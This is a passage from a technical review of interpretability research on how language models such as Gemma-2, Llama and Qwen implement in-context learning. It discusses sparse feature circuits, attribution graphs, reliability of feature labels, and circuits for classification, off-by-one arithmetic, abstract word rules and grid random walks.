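score(i, T) = sum over all tokens j of type T of z_i(j) (d_i · ∇m_j)

where z_i(j) is the feature's activation at token j, d_i its direction and ∇m_j the gradient of the metric m at that token. Apart from the sign, this is attribution patching with zero as the replacement value. If a feature has activations of 4, 3 and 5 at three arrows, and the metric changes by 0.1, 0.2 and 0.1 per unit of activation, its score is 0.4 + 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.5. As described earlier, the metric covers every pair in the prompt except the first.

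Kharlapenko and colleagues then set all features outside the circuit to zero and measured faithfulness, a normalised score on which 1 means full performance. Zero is a more natural value for a feature than for an attention head, because most features are inactive at most tokens. Circuits of 500 nodes reached about 0.6 on average. Circuits of 10 to 60 nodes reached the same score when they zeroed features only in layers 11 and 12, but this is a much easier test because the other layers keep all their features.

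A circuit with 500 nodes is too large to understand node by node, and a score of 0.6 leaves much of the behaviour unexplained. Harming performance also required removing several hundred top features from the full Gemma-1 2B model, compared with a few tens in the smaller models that Marks and colleagues studied. Kharlapenko and colleagues often saw several competing features for the same task, which could be part of the reason.

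The search covered only layers 10 to 17, so the circuit leaves out more than half of the network. The stated reasons are that the earlier layers mostly process individual tokens and that the attribution scores there were unreliable. The scores correlated poorly with the true effects before layer 6, and for attention outputs and MLPs they became adequate only in the last third of the model.

The circuits were fairly specific to their tasks. For each task, the researchers removed the highest-scoring nodes until faithfulness fell to 0.3, then tested the model on all the other tasks. Performance fell mainly on the original task and closely related ones, such as other translation tasks. Naming a person's language and naming a place's language also depended on some of the same nodes.

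### From detection to execution

The circuit search also found task-detection features, which are active on the token that completes an example of a task. One is active on "-ing" verbs in phrases such as "by sending". In a few-shot prompt, the two kinds of feature are active in different places. The table shows the distribution of their total activation in Gemma-1 2B, averaged over all tasks.

| Token type | Task-execution features | Task-detection features |
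|---|---|---|
| Arrow | 89.8% | 0.0% |
| Output | 6.5% | 96.8% |
| Input | 3.2% | 3.2% |
| Newline | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Instruction | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Part of this split comes from how the researchers chose the features. They extracted the execution features from vectors taken at arrows and the detection features by steering at outputs, so each kind was likely to be active where they had looked for it. The features' behaviour in ordinary text, which has no arrows, is evidence that depends less on this selection.

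To test whether detection features activate execution features, Kharlapenko and colleagues picked the strongest of each kind for every task. They then removed the detection feature's direction and measured how much the execution feature's activation fell. It fell substantially for most tasks, and the translation tasks were closely connected with one another. The link was unusually weak for two tasks, naming a person's profession and turning a verb into its "-ing" form.

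There may be a simple explanation for professions. Kharlapenko and colleagues report that some tasks had no single detection feature at that point in the network, only several narrower ones, such as a feature for journalism. Removing the strongest would then leave the others in place. This explanation works less well for "-ing" forms, because they found a clear detection feature for those.

The experiment kept the attention patterns fixed, so it tested only whether detection features change the information that heads carry, not whether they affect where the heads attend. If a detection feature mainly attracts attention to an output, removing it would have had little effect in this test.

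The overall route matches the one Bakalova and colleagues found in Gemma-2 2B, where example outputs send information to the last separator. It is less clear that detection features carry the rule. Kharlapenko and colleagues show one feature that is active on country names in ordinary news text, even when the text contains no input-output pair. In a few-shot prompt, it might just indicate that the outputs are countries. Gemma-2 2B needs little more than the output type on Person-Sport, but it failed on Country-Capital when the pairs were mismatched. Mismatched pairs could also test what a detection feature encodes. If the feature stayed equally active, it would encode the type of the output and not the relation between input and output.

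### What the grouping hides

In the running prompt, Chisinau, Tbilisi and Dodoma would all be in the same group of output tokens. A connection between two features in this group could mean that Chisinau affects Tbilisi, or just that an earlier layer affects a later one at the position of Tbilisi. The graph would look the same in both cases. On Capitalization in Gemma-2 2B, the parallel circuit lacked links between outputs, such as one from Chisinau to Tbilisi in the running prompt.

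Grouping also adds up a feature's effects at different positions, which may cancel out. A feature that helps at the first output and hurts equally at the third would score zero, even though it affects the answer at both.

The restriction to layers 10 to 17 makes it even harder to see contextualization. In Gemma-2 2B, examples mostly affect one another in the lower half of the network. If Gemma-1 2B works the same way, much of this interaction would happen before layer 10, where the circuit begins. The sparse feature circuit is therefore poor evidence that the examples don't interact.

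One could test this in Gemma-2 2B by finding a detection feature at Tbilisi and cutting the edge from Chisinau to Tbilisi. If the feature became less active, it would be one of the things contextualization changes.

### Circuit tracing in Gemma-2 2B

Attribution graphs keep every token separate and could therefore show links between examples. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) introduced them at Anthropic, and Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues' open-source library applies them to Gemma-2 2B. A graph describes the computation on one prompt:

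1. Run the model on the prompt and use transcoders to find the active features in every MLP.
2. For each MLP, add an error node that contains whatever the transcoder failed to reconstruct, so that the total equals the model's real activation.
3. Keep the attention patterns and the scaling factors of the normalisation at the values they had in this run.
4. Work backwards from the most likely next tokens to find how much each feature contributes to each later feature and to the output, then remove the weakest nodes and edges.

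When attention and normalisation are held fixed, the input to each feature is the sum of contributions from earlier features, tokens and error nodes. One backward pass computes all the contributions to a feature exactly, without the approximation used in ordinary attribution patching. However, these contributions are exact only for the partly frozen model.

A feature u at Dodoma could contribute to a feature v at the last separator through an attention head. If the head puts the weight p on Dodoma, the contribution is

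contribution = z_u p (e_v · M d_u)

where M is the fixed linear map from what the head reads to what it writes. The weight p is a constant here. If it is 0.3, the graph will show how much information passes through the head, but not why the head attends to Dodoma. As Hanna and colleagues acknowledge, such graphs often miss features that matter for attention.

This is a serious limitation for few-shot prompts because the graphs can't explain how heads at the last separator find the example outputs. They also couldn't fully explain how a few clear examples outweigh many ambiguous ones, because a graph with fixed attention can show changes in the values but not in the keys. Neuronpedia (2026), a website for exploring features, has since added a tool for graphs that also trace attention.

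The main published examples for Gemma-2 2B are not few-shot prompts. In one of them, the model completes "Fact: The capital of the state containing Dallas is". The graph contains features for Texas between those for Dallas and the answer "Austin", along with direct shortcuts from Dallas to Austin. To test the role of the Texas features, Hanna and colleagues multiplied those features' activations by −4 and set features for California to ten times their original activation. The most likely answer changed from "Austin" (44%) to "Sacramento" (30%). Because these interventions are strong, they show that the features can determine the state, but not how much the model normally depends on them.

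The graph may still be informative about the running prompt. It includes a group of features at the last token, in layers 7, 16, 17 and 21, that the researchers labelled "capital cities / say a capital city". A few-shot prompt about capitals might activate some of the same features without containing the word "capital". Those features would then act as task-execution features, and the graph could show how later MLPs combine them with information about Germany, a step the position-level circuits leave out. A simple first test would be to compare the active features on the two kinds of prompt.

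Graphs also grow quickly with the length of the prompt. With 100 active features per layer, each token has about 2,600 across Gemma-2 2B's 26 layers. The running prompt would have more than 36,000, even if every country and capital were a single token. Hanna and colleagues therefore limit the number of features they trace. In many graphs, too much of the output also comes from error nodes, which no one can interpret.

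A joint review by Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations describes attribution graphs as traces of one execution, not general algorithms. A graph for the running prompt would explain only the answer "Berlin", and finding what all country-capital prompts have in common would take many graphs. Transcoder weights might avoid the need for so many graphs because they are the same for every prompt, but *Circuit Insights* describes interference from parts of the model that depend on context. Ameisen and colleagues try to reduce this interference by giving more weight to features that are often active together.

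Lindsey and colleagues list as an open question whether models form new circuits during in-context learning or reuse existing ones. The task-execution feature for antonyms is also active in ordinary text, which suggests reuse, at least for simple tasks. But Kharlapenko and colleagues deliberately chose clear, discrete tasks that were likely to have their own features, so their results may not hold for rules the model has never encountered.

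### How reliable are the labels?

Researchers or another language model have to label each feature. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026), GPT-5 mini labels a feature of Gemma-2 2B using five texts that activate it and the tokens it promotes and suppresses most. The label can be wrong, because the five texts can easily have something else in common.

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tested for this problem in candidate reasoning features. Like earlier studies, they chose the 100 features whose activation differed most between texts with and without reasoning. They then inserted a few words or short phrases associated with each feature into texts without reasoning. Across 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, this activated 45–90% of the features. For the rest, they used a language model to help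 find texts without reasoning that activated the feature, and paraphrases of real reasoning that did not. None of the features met the researchers' criteria for a genuine reasoning feature.

The L1 penalty may be part of the explanation. In a simplified case where the features are perpendicular, the penalty reduces every activation by λ/2 and sets any activation smaller than that to zero. Suppose λ is 1 and a recurring word such as "wait" has a strength of 2 along a single feature, which leaves it with an activation of 1.5. If the reasoning also has a strength of 2 but is spread evenly over 100 features, each has an activation of only 0.2 and is set to zero. The autoencoder then represents the word but not the reasoning that usually comes with it. Ma and colleagues present their version of this argument as motivation for the experiments, not as a model of how autoencoders train.

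Their criticism applies only partly to in-context learning. Kharlapenko and colleagues selected their execution features by testing whether they made the model perform a task, which is stronger evidence than finding that a feature activates more on one set of texts than another. In Ma and colleagues' small steering test, performance on reasoning benchmarks changed little. But a feature's effect on the answer doesn't establish what the feature represents, and researchers still name the task features partly from the texts that activate them.

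A feature can also track a property closely without being important to the model's computation. In transformers trained on modular arithmetic, *Low-Dimensional Execution Manifolds in Transformer Learning Dynamics* (2026) found three to five features that closely tracked properties such as the number of marked tokens. Setting them to zero hardly lowered accuracy. These models learned a single task from scratch, so they are a weak guide to Gemma, but the result shows why an ablation is necessary.

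The features researchers find can also depend on the type of autoencoder. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) looked for features that recur across four in-context tasks. Two types of autoencoder had a small group of shared features, while a third had much less overlap, with no two tasks sharing more than 13% of their combined features. A finding that two tasks use different features may therefore partly reflect the choice of autoencoder. None of the features from these tasks was also selected for facts about cities and countries, which fits the idea that a model encodes the task separately from the fact it retrieves.

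A good automated score for how well a label fits a feature may not show that the feature reflects something the model learned. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, a 2025 paper, claims that a transformer with random weights can score as well as a trained one.

Researchers who build these tools accept some of these points. Hanna and colleagues say it is still unclear how best to evaluate feature labels. Lindsey and colleagues treat attribution graphs as hypotheses that need confirmation from interventions or other tests. Barez and colleagues list the approach's dependence on feature quality as one of its drawbacks.

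This answer is reasonable for causal claims, but an intervention can succeed even when the feature's label is wrong. For example, the antonym feature is active on "and" in "hot and cold". If it were equally active on "and" in "bread and butter", it would represent something broader, such as the second half of a familiar pair, but adding it after "hot →" might still make the model answer "cold".

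## Do classification, arithmetic and abstract rules use the same circuit?

In Gemma-2 2B, information about each example gathers at that example's output, then moves from all the outputs to the last separator. Studies of text classification, arithmetic and abstract rules have found much the same route, although the information carried depends on the task. Random walks on a grid have no separate examples, and ordinary induction seems enough to explain how well a model predicts them.

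### Labels that summarise their examples

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) proposed in *Label Words are Anchors* that, in a classification prompt, information from the text before each label moves to that label in early layers, then from the labels to the last position in later layers. They studied GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-J (6 billion) on four datasets about sentiment, question types, news topics and emotions. Each prompt had one example per class, such as a film review followed by "Sentiment: Positive".

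To test the first part, they stopped the labels from attending to any earlier words in five layers at a time. This changed the models' predictions substantially when done in the first five layers but hardly at all in the last five. Doing the same to random non-label words had little effect.

For the second part, they compared the last position's attention to each label with the model's prediction. In later layers, the AUC-ROC score approached 0.8. Given one prompt where the model chose a label and one where it didn't, the label received more attention in the first nearly 80% of the time, compared with 50% if attention and prediction were unrelated. Rescaling the attention gave causal evidence. With scaling factors learned from four extra examples per class, GPT-2 XL's average accuracy rose from 51.9% to 68.6%.

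Wang and colleagues also tried replacing the examples with a few stored activations.

| What remains of the examples | GPT-2 XL | GPT-J |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 51.9% | 56.8% |
| Activations at the labels and template words | 45.0% | 55.6% |
| Activations at random other words and template words | 40.0% | 31.5% |
| Only the text of the labels and template | 38.8% | 40.8% |

GPT-J lost little accuracy when it kept only the activations at the labels and at template words such as "Review:" and "Sentiment:". It did much worse when given only the text of those labels and template words, so the activations contain more than the words themselves. The label activations were not enough alone, because without the template activations the model favoured common words such as "the" over the labels. The colon after "Sentiment" comes after the review, so its activation could also contain information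 about the review.

Words outside the labels and template also carry some of the information. The researchers drew 20 random sets of these words and kept the set that produced predictions best matching those from the full prompt. With that set, GPT-J still reached 52.3%.

### Retrieving the labels of similar texts

Cho, Kato and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting In-context Learning Inference Circuit in Large Language Models*, proposed a more detailed circuit for classification. They used six datasets and four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. For a film review, the circuit works like this:

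1. The colon in "sentiment:" collects an encoding of the review.
2. The label after it, such as "positive", reads from the colon and combines this encoding with its own meaning.
3. The last colon, which encodes the new review, attends to the labels of similar reviews and copies them.

The last two steps form an induction circuit that matches texts by meaning instead of matching identical tokens.

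For the first step, Cho and colleagues compared the models' activations with sentence embeddings from a separate model. They measured how many of each text's 64 nearest neighbours were the same in both sets of vectors. Activations at the colon matched best, and the match improved when more examples came before the text. This resembles contextualization in Gemma-2 2B, but a similarity score does not show that the model uses the improvement.

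In the second step, about as many heads copied information from the colon to the label when the label was wrong as when it was right. The model therefore seems to merge a text with its label whether or not the label is correct. Some heads were more selective in the third step, but fewer than half of those that attended strongly to the labels attended strongly to the correct ones.

### The dispute over separators and similarity

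Cho and colleagues tested the circuit in Llama 3 8B by setting selected attention connections to zero. The table shows accuracy with four examples when they did this in every layer.

| Connections removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 68.6% |
| Example texts to their colons | 38.0% |
| New text to the last colon | 40.2% |
| Example colons to their labels | 65.1% |
| Labels to the last colon | 58.3% |

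Removing the same number of random connections lowered accuracy by at most 1.6 points. The model got 50.7% without any examples, and guessing would give 32.5%.

The examples therefore add 17.9 points, and the model loses 10.2 of these when the last colon cannot read the labels. More than half of the benefit depends on the connections between the last colon and the labels, so the rest must come through other routes. Cho and colleagues suggest several, including one in which each colon reads from earlier colons.

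As Bakalova and colleagues objected, removing connections doesn't test whether the three steps are sufficient, because the bypasses still work. A test of sufficiency would keep only the three steps intact and check whether accuracy stayed near 68.6%. A large drop would mean the circuit also needs the bypasses.

Cutting the example texts off from their colons lowered accuracy to 38.0%, 12.7 points below accuracy with no examples. Losing information about the examples would not by itself explain such a large drop. The result fits Bakalova and colleagues' suggestion that these connections carry information about the template. Alternatively, the labels may have misled the model once they were detached from their texts.

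The two studies agree more about the connection from colon to label than the dispute suggests. Removing that connection lowered performance by only 3.4 points. In Gemma-2 2B, each output can read directly from its input, and the earlier separators matter little on ordinary prompts. In Llama 3 8B, a label can also read the review directly if it can't read the colon.

The templates may explain some of the remaining difference. The Gemma prompts separate input from output with a tab, which gives no clue to the task. Cho and colleagues used "sentiment:", "target:" or "topic:", although Bakalova and colleagues describe the word as "label". A model can start to work out a review's sentiment at "sentiment:", so the colon is a useful place for later tokens to read from.

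The disagreement about similarity may come from differences between the tasks. The key and query swaps showed that Gemma-2 2B didn't need to favour examples that resembled the query, but all the examples in those prompts demonstrated the same rule. In a sentiment prompt, some example labels are right for the new review and others are wrong, so a head that copies labels has to copy the right ones.

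One could test this by replacing the query vectors at the last colon of a prompt about a positive review with those from a prompt about a negative review. The heads should then attend to negative labels, and the answer should change.

### Working out the number to add

Arithmetic needs something other than copying, because the answer may not appear anywhere in the prompt. *Understanding In-context Learning of Addition via Activation Subspaces* (Hu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) studies tasks such as 5 → 8, 1 → 4, 2 → ?, in which the model has to infer that it should add 3. Llama-3-8B was accurate for a range of added numbers, and the paper traces this ability to just three attention heads. It describes the problem as extracting a signal from each example, aggregating the signals into a rule and applying the rule to the new input. These are the same general steps as in Gemma-2 2B, but here the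 signal has to encode the difference between two numbers.

*Function Induction and Task Generalization* gives a more detailed account for Gemma-2 9B. Its main task is ordinary addition with 1 added to each answer, as in "1+1=3, 2+2=5, 3+3=?", where the right continuation is 7. The researchers patched in activations from prompts with correct sums. Both prompts require addition, so the patches isolate the extra 1. They propose the following steps:

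1. At each "=", early layers compute the ordinary sum. After "1+1=", the model expects 2.
2. At the answer that follows, 3, previous-token heads read from the "=". The activation there can then record the difference between the expected and actual answers.
3. At the last "=", other heads read from the earlier answers and write the function "add 1". The researchers call these function-induction heads.
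4. Heads in the last two layers help to combine this with the ordinary sum, 6, to produce 7.

Path patching supports the connections between the heads. The idea that the second step records a discrepancy is an interpretation of those connections.

Off-by-one addition depends on the function-induction heads. With 16 examples, Gemma-2 9B got 86% of the problems right. Replacing the outputs of six of these heads with outputs from ordinary addition reduced accuracy to 0%. The model still added correctly but left out the extra 1 every time. Replacing the outputs of six random heads had little effect.

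The researchers also added the heads' outputs to simple prompts such as "2=2, 3=", where the model would normally answer 3. Each head contributed something different:

- L39H7 raised the logit of the next number, 4.
- L32H1 raised the logits of all digits above 3.
- L24H9 lowered the logit of 3 itself.
- L28H6 lowered the logit of 2.

Together, the outputs of nine heads favoured the input plus one. The last position therefore combines partial signals from several heads as well as information from several examples.

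The search for this circuit used prompts with only four examples, so it may have missed heads that become important with more examples. The model was right on 33% of these prompts. The researchers also acknowledge that the circuit does not fully meet their criteria for faithfulness and completeness.

The same six heads help with other shifts, such as adding 2, moving a multiple-choice answer one letter along, or moving a letter two places along the alphabet. Removing them greatly reduced accuracy on all these tasks, though the model kept some ability on the two letter tasks.

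The six heads also help with addition in base 8, but the model often fails to work out when to apply the correction they can supply. In base 8, 25 + 16 is 43 instead of 41, because the last digit carries over at 8. A model that has already computed the base-10 answer can correct it by adding 2 to the last digit, but only when there is a carry. With 32 examples, Gemma-2 9B did not change 83 of the 100 answers that needed this correction, and it changed 7 of 100 that were already right. With the six heads removed, it never changed an answer.

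The off-by-one circuit includes the edges from the outputs to the last separator, as in Gemma-2 2B, but it also depends on the earlier separators. This makes sense if each "=" contains the sum that the model predicted. The text of an off-by-one example doesn't include that sum, so the position of the answer has to get it from the "=" or compute it again. In a country-capital example, the position of "Chisinau" can get the information directly from "Moldova".

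The proposed steps also imply that earlier examples should affect how the model processes later ones. After "1+1=3", the model might already predict 5 when it reaches "2+2=". The discrepancy at the second example would then be smaller, and the model would have to represent the extra 1 there in some other way.

### Rules over arbitrary words

Wessel (2026), in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, studied rules that do not depend on what the words mean. Each example consists of three random words. Under the ABA rule, the third word repeats the first, as in "lamp, cloud, lamp", and under the ABB rule it repeats the second. The query gives two new words and the model has to supply the third. The workshop paper builds on a circuit that Yang, Campbell and colleagues had found in larger models, with three kinds of heads:

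1. Symbolic abstraction heads work at the third word of each example and encode the words by their roles, such as "same as the first".
2. Symbolic induction heads work at the last position and infer which role comes next.
3. Retrieval heads find the word in the query that has this role and copy it.

If the first two words are the input and the third is the output, these stages correspond to the three kinds of edge in the parallel circuit. These edges run from each input to its output, from the outputs to the last position, and from the query to the last position.

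Some of the same attention heads appear across tasks. With ten examples, the five strongest symbolic induction heads in Gemma-2 2B were L14H0, L12H1, L14H1, L17H3 and L15H0. All five were among the ten heads that recurred in Bakalova and colleagues' function-vector lists, and L14H0 ranked first on every task that Adler and colleagues tested. The symbolic induction test used random words and new rules, so this overlap is good evidence that different tasks share part of a circuit in Gemma-2 2B.

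Wessel also varied the number of examples. On the ABA rule, Gemma-2 2B got 17% of prompts right with one example, 93% with four and 99% with ten. Wessel scored heads by inserting their output from a second prompt and measuring how far the prediction shifted. For abstraction and induction heads, the second prompt uses the other rule, and the score measures the shift towards the word that the other rule would pick in the current prompt. For retrieval heads, the second prompt has the same rule but a different answer, and the score measures the shift towards that answer. The score of L14H0 rose from 1.4 with one example to 9.0 with ten, and four of the five leading induction heads stayed in the top five throughout. Wessel concludes that more examples strengthen the signal in an existing circuit instead of recruiting new heads.

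These scores come only from prompts that the model answered correctly, so they don't measure what the heads did when it failed, as it did on the large majority of prompts with one example of the ABA rule. The growth in the abstraction heads' scores is also hard to interpret, because the researcher patched these heads at the third word of every example, which means one position in the shortest prompts and ten in the longest.

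The claim of steady amplification fits Gemma-2 2B better than Qwen 3-4B. Qwen's leading induction head scored 2.2 with one example, 3.5 with two and only 1.7 with ten. No other head stayed in the top five for that stage, and Wessel notes that influence seemed to spread across more heads. However, Qwen's leading retrieval heads scored higher with ten examples than with one.

Patching gives more direct evidence. Wessel took head outputs from prompts with ten examples and inserted them into prompts with one example. The table shows the resulting accuracy.

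| Heads patched | Gemma, ABA | Gemma, ABB | Qwen, ABA | Qwen, ABB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.5% | 57.0% | 27.0% | 55.0% |
| Abstraction | 19.5% | 57.5% | 57.0% | 72.5% |
| Induction | 70.5% | 84.0% | 82.5% | 86.0% |
| Induction, from a prompt with other words | 54.0% | 78.0% | 56.0% | 68.5% |
| Retrieval | 67.0% | 81.5% | 86.0% | 89.5% |
| All three kinds | 87.5% | 93.0% | 95.5% | 97.0% |
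| Random | 9.0% | 47.0% | 30.0% | 59.5% |

In most of these tests, the two prompts have the same query, so patching the heads could transfer the answer rather than the rule. This is especially likely for retrieval heads, which copy the answer. The test with different words avoids this problem, and patching the induction heads still raised Gemma's accuracy on ABA from 16.5% to 54.0%, so these heads must carry some information about the rule itself. Patching the abstraction heads hardly helped Gemma, which makes the first stage the least certain part of its circuit.

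The later stages can work without examples. With only two words in the prompt, Gemma-2 2B followed the ABA rule 1% of the time. Patching seven induction heads and nine retrieval heads raised this to 56%. Adding a function vector for the rule at layer 12 raised it to 86%, but only 13% remained when Wessel also disabled the retrieval heads. Disabling the induction heads instead left 65%. On ABB, disabling the induction heads made no difference, so the vector could fully replace their output there.

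However, Wessel multiplied the vector by 25 before adding it. At its original size, the vector raised accuracy on ABA to only 2%. The experiment shows that the later heads can use a strong signal about the rule, but not that a signal of normal strength is enough.

Another test used letter patterns such as "a b c → a b d", where the model has to change a letter instead of repeating one. In Gemma-2 2B, L14H0 was again the leading induction head and L18H6 the leading retrieval head, but the leading abstraction heads were mostly different. The heads that first process the examples therefore seem to vary more between tasks than those that collect and apply the rule.

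### Random walks on a grid

In 2025, Park and colleagues tested a task with no separate examples. They placed 16 words on a four-by-four grid and generated a sequence by moving at random from each word to a neighbouring one. The model received only the sequence, but after enough words it mostly predicted valid neighbours. Its activations also came to resemble the grid. When the researchers averaged each word's activations and plotted the averages in two dimensions, neighbouring words lay close together.

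Park and colleagues argued that this reorganisation allows the model to perform the task. Their main evidence was that the grid pattern became clearest shortly before accuracy began to rise rapidly.

Induction is a simpler explanation because it doesn't require the model to infer the grid. If "apple bird" and "apple house" have both occurred, an induction head can promote "bird" and "house" the next time "apple" appears. Both are valid answers, because every word that followed "apple" was one of its neighbours on the grid.

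Other researchers tested this explanation in Llama-3.1-8B by removing attention heads. Removing the 32 strongest induction heads lowered accuracy sharply, although it still improved as the sequence got longer. Removing the strongest previous-token heads stopped accuracy from improving further. Removing 32 random heads lowered accuracy only slightly.

Removing the induction heads lowered accuracy but left the grid pattern intact, so the pattern is not sufficient for the task. It could still be necessary, because removing the previous-token heads damaged both the pattern and accuracy. To settle this, researchers would have to disrupt the pattern while preserving the information about which word came before.

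Previous-token heads could also produce the pattern as a side effect. They add information about the previous word to the current one, and in this task the previous word is always a neighbour. The average activation for "apple" over many occurrences would therefore contain some information about each of its neighbours. In a simulation, the researchers gave the 16 words random vectors and mixed each vector once with those of its neighbours. This was enough to make the grid appear in the plot.

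The simulation doesn't explain why the pattern appears only late in the sequence, even though previous-token heads are active from the start. Separately, Lepori and colleagues (2026) found that models encode the layout but are poor at using it for other spatial questions. This also suggests that the pattern affects the model's behaviour less than its appearance implies.

### What the tasks share

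Information moves in two steps that are similar across these tasks. First, information from one token moves a short distance to a later token, which can then encode how the two tokens are related. The last position then collects information from many of these later tokens.

| Task | Where the information gathers | What the last position collects |
|---|---|---|
| Countries and capitals | The capitals | The rule |
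| Text classification | The labels | Labels, especially those of similar texts |
| Off-by-one addition | The answers | The function "add 1" |
| ABA and ABB | The third word of each example | The rule |
| Grid walk | Each word that follows another | Words that followed the current one |

The computation at the last position depends on whether the prompt already contains the answer. In classification and the grid walk, the model can copy an earlier word but has to select the right one. In the other tasks, it has to apply a rule to the query.

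In *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, Wang and colleagues found that the signals from separate examples combine roughly by addition, with more weight on clear examples than on ambiguous ones. This works well when all the examples demonstrate the same rule. Simple addition would fail in classification, because it would favour the most common label whatever the new text said. An example's similarity to the query can therefore matter in classification, even if it doesn't matter for matching countries to capitals.

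The separators' role also varies. They seem most useful when the model has already computed something at those tokens that the output needs, such as an expected sum or the sentiment of a review.

It is less clear whether, or how much, the examples also change one another before aggregation (the contextualization step) in arithmetic and abstract-rule tasks. The classification study found better encodings of a text after more examples, but the studies of arithmetic and abstract rules did not isolate the links between examples. Their results do support the aggregation step in those tasks.

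## How far do the findings transfer to other models?

Most of the comparisons so far changed the task. When the model changes too, "the same circuit" can mean several things. Another model may contain the same types of component, such as function-vector heads. It may move information between positions by the same route. It may use the same individual heads, though this makes sense only for models with the same layout of layers and heads. Or it may follow the same algorithm, computing the same things in the same order, even if different heads compute them.

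Findings about the types of component in a model transfer most widely. Yin and Steinhardt found function-vector heads in models from three families (though the scores were very low in some), and Kharlapenko and colleagues could clean task vectors in both Phi-3 and Gemma. Kong and colleagues cite several earlier studies, including Tigges and colleagues (2024), that found similar circuits across models and model sizes. The other three kinds of transfer need more specific tests.

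### The route in larger Gemma-2 models

Bakalova and colleagues ran the circuits they had chosen for Gemma-2 2B on the 9B and 27B models, without choosing new edges. Each cell below gives the accuracy of the full model, the parallel circuit and the chosen circuit, with ten examples. (For Copying, the chosen circuit is the parallel one.)

| Task | 2B | 9B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present-Past | 99 / 93 / 94 | 100 / 84 / 98 | 100 / 88 / 98 |
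| Country-Capital | 88 / 41 / 80 | 90 / 78 / 89 | 89 / 80 / 89 |
| Copying | 100 / 96 / 96 | 100 / 100 / 100 | 100 / 99 / 99 |
| Capitalization | 99 / 55 / 97 | 100 / 16 / 97 | 100 / 34 / 90 |
| Person-Sport | 91 / 80 / 87 | 96 / 85 / 93 | 97 / 86 / 94 |

In the larger models, the chosen circuits keep at least 90% of the full model's accuracy on every task. This is better evidence than the same figure for the 2B model, because the researchers picked the edges without using the larger models. Google trained the 27B model without distillation, so distillation isn't needed to produce this route.

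The 90% claim for the larger models applies to prompts with ten examples. With three examples, the Capitalization circuit scores 81% in the 9B model, where the full model scores 95%, and 86% in the 27B model, where the full model scores 96%. The circuits for the other four tasks still keep at least 95% of the full model's performance.

Whether the links between examples matter more or less in larger models depends on the task. They matter less on Country-Capital, because the parallel circuit does much better in the larger models, and more on Capitalization, because the parallel circuit drops from 55% in the 2B model to 16% in the 9B model and 34% in the 27B model. These changes are far larger than sampling error, except for the difference between 78% and 80% on Country-Capital.

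Perhaps a larger model needs less help to recognise "Georgia" as a country, but is also more likely to repeat a word unchanged when it has no information that the outputs are capitalized. The 9B model's parallel circuit even got worse on Capitalization with more examples, from 27% with three to 16% with ten. The researchers sorted the wrong answers by type only for the 2B model. Doing the same for the 9B model would show whether most of its errors are words repeated unchanged.

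The larger models also depend more on links between distant examples. On Capitalization with ten examples, restricting the circuit to links between neighbouring examples gives 94% in the 2B model, 82% in the 9B model and 68% in the 27B model. A shortage of layers for passing information from one example to the next probably doesn't explain these results, because the larger models have more layers but do worse under the restriction.

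The earlier separators matter little at any model size. With ten examples, cutting all their edges lowers accuracy by at most 3 points in the 9B model and 5 points in the 27B model.

These results concern only the route that information takes. Bakalova and colleagues studied only the 2B model to find out what each edge carries and which heads form it, so the same edge could carry the rule in one model and mostly the output type in another.

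### Which other models could test the route?

For six models outside the family, Bakalova and colleagues measured accuracy but traced no circuits. These are the results with ten examples.

| Model | Present-Past | Person-Sport | Capitalization | Country-Capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B | 99% | 91% | 99% | 88% |
| Phi-2 | 98% | 83% | 98% | 88% |
| SmolLM2 | 97% | 71% | 100% | 91% |
| Falcon3 | 95% | 60% | 100% | 69% |
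| Llama 3 | 63% | 28% | 71% | 41% |
| Qwen2 | 59% | 27% | 66% | 45% |
| Qwen2 3B | 58% | 20% | 63% | 42% |

Phi-2 is the obvious candidate for a replication because it nearly matches Gemma on three tasks and does reasonably well on Person-Sport. SmolLM2 would also work for those three tasks. Capitalization and Country-Capital are the most useful to repeat, since the parallel circuit fails on both in Gemma-2 2B and different links repair it in each task.

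Surprisingly, Llama and Qwen still fail to capitalize about a third of the words after ten examples. The tab-and-newline format, or the way their tokenizers split it, may be part of the problem. If so, other separators might make the models usable for circuit tracing.

### A circuit for classification in three other families

Gao and Gao provide the most detailed account of models other than Gemma. They studied the base versions of Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.2-3B on prompts with up to twelve examples. Each example is a sentence, an arrow and an arbitrary label, such as "bar" for complaints and "foo" for compliments, so the model has to learn from the prompt which label belongs to which class.

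Their measure is the margin, the log-probability of the right label minus that of the other one. A margin of 1 nat means that the model considers the right label about 2.7 times as likely. They propose the following steps:

1. At each label, about twenty heads in the middle layers read the sentence before it and write the sentence's class into the residual stream.
2. At the last arrow, other heads encode the class of the new sentence.
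3. About ninety "reader" heads in the upper layers attend to labels whose stored class matches the new sentence, and copy the identity of those labels.
4. Later heads and MLPs turn this information into logits, while about two dozen "brake" heads push against the most recent label.

A label position therefore stores both the class of the sentence and the identity of the label. In the heads that read from this position, the class affects the keys, and so where the heads attend, while the label's identity affects the values, and so what they copy.

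Gao and Gao tested this split in Qwen3-4B by patching the keys and values of the eight sharpest readers separately. Swapping "foo" and "bar" throughout the prompt shifted the margin by −7.18 nats. The readers' values at the label positions accounted for −2.16 of this, while their keys moved the margin slightly the other way. On a different set of prompts, replacing one sentence with a sentence of the other class shifted the margin by −2.87. The keys accounted for −0.55 of this, and the values had almost no effect. Replacing the sentence with one of the same class had little effect.

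They also tested whether the model compares the new sentence with the examples. Changing the class of the new sentence shifted the margin by −1.33 nats, and patching the outputs of two heads, L22H10 and L23H26, reproduced 40% of that shift. Almost all of the patching effect disappeared when the researchers held the attention queries in layers 24 to 35 at their original values. The class of the new sentence influences the answer largely by changing where later heads attend. This experiment is close to the query swap suggested in the previous section for settling whether classification depends on similarity.

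### How the model decides whether to use the labels

The readers must put their attention somewhere even when no label is useful. They then attend mostly to the first position in the prompt, which researchers call an attention sink. Gao and Gao write the share of a reader's attention that goes to the matching labels as

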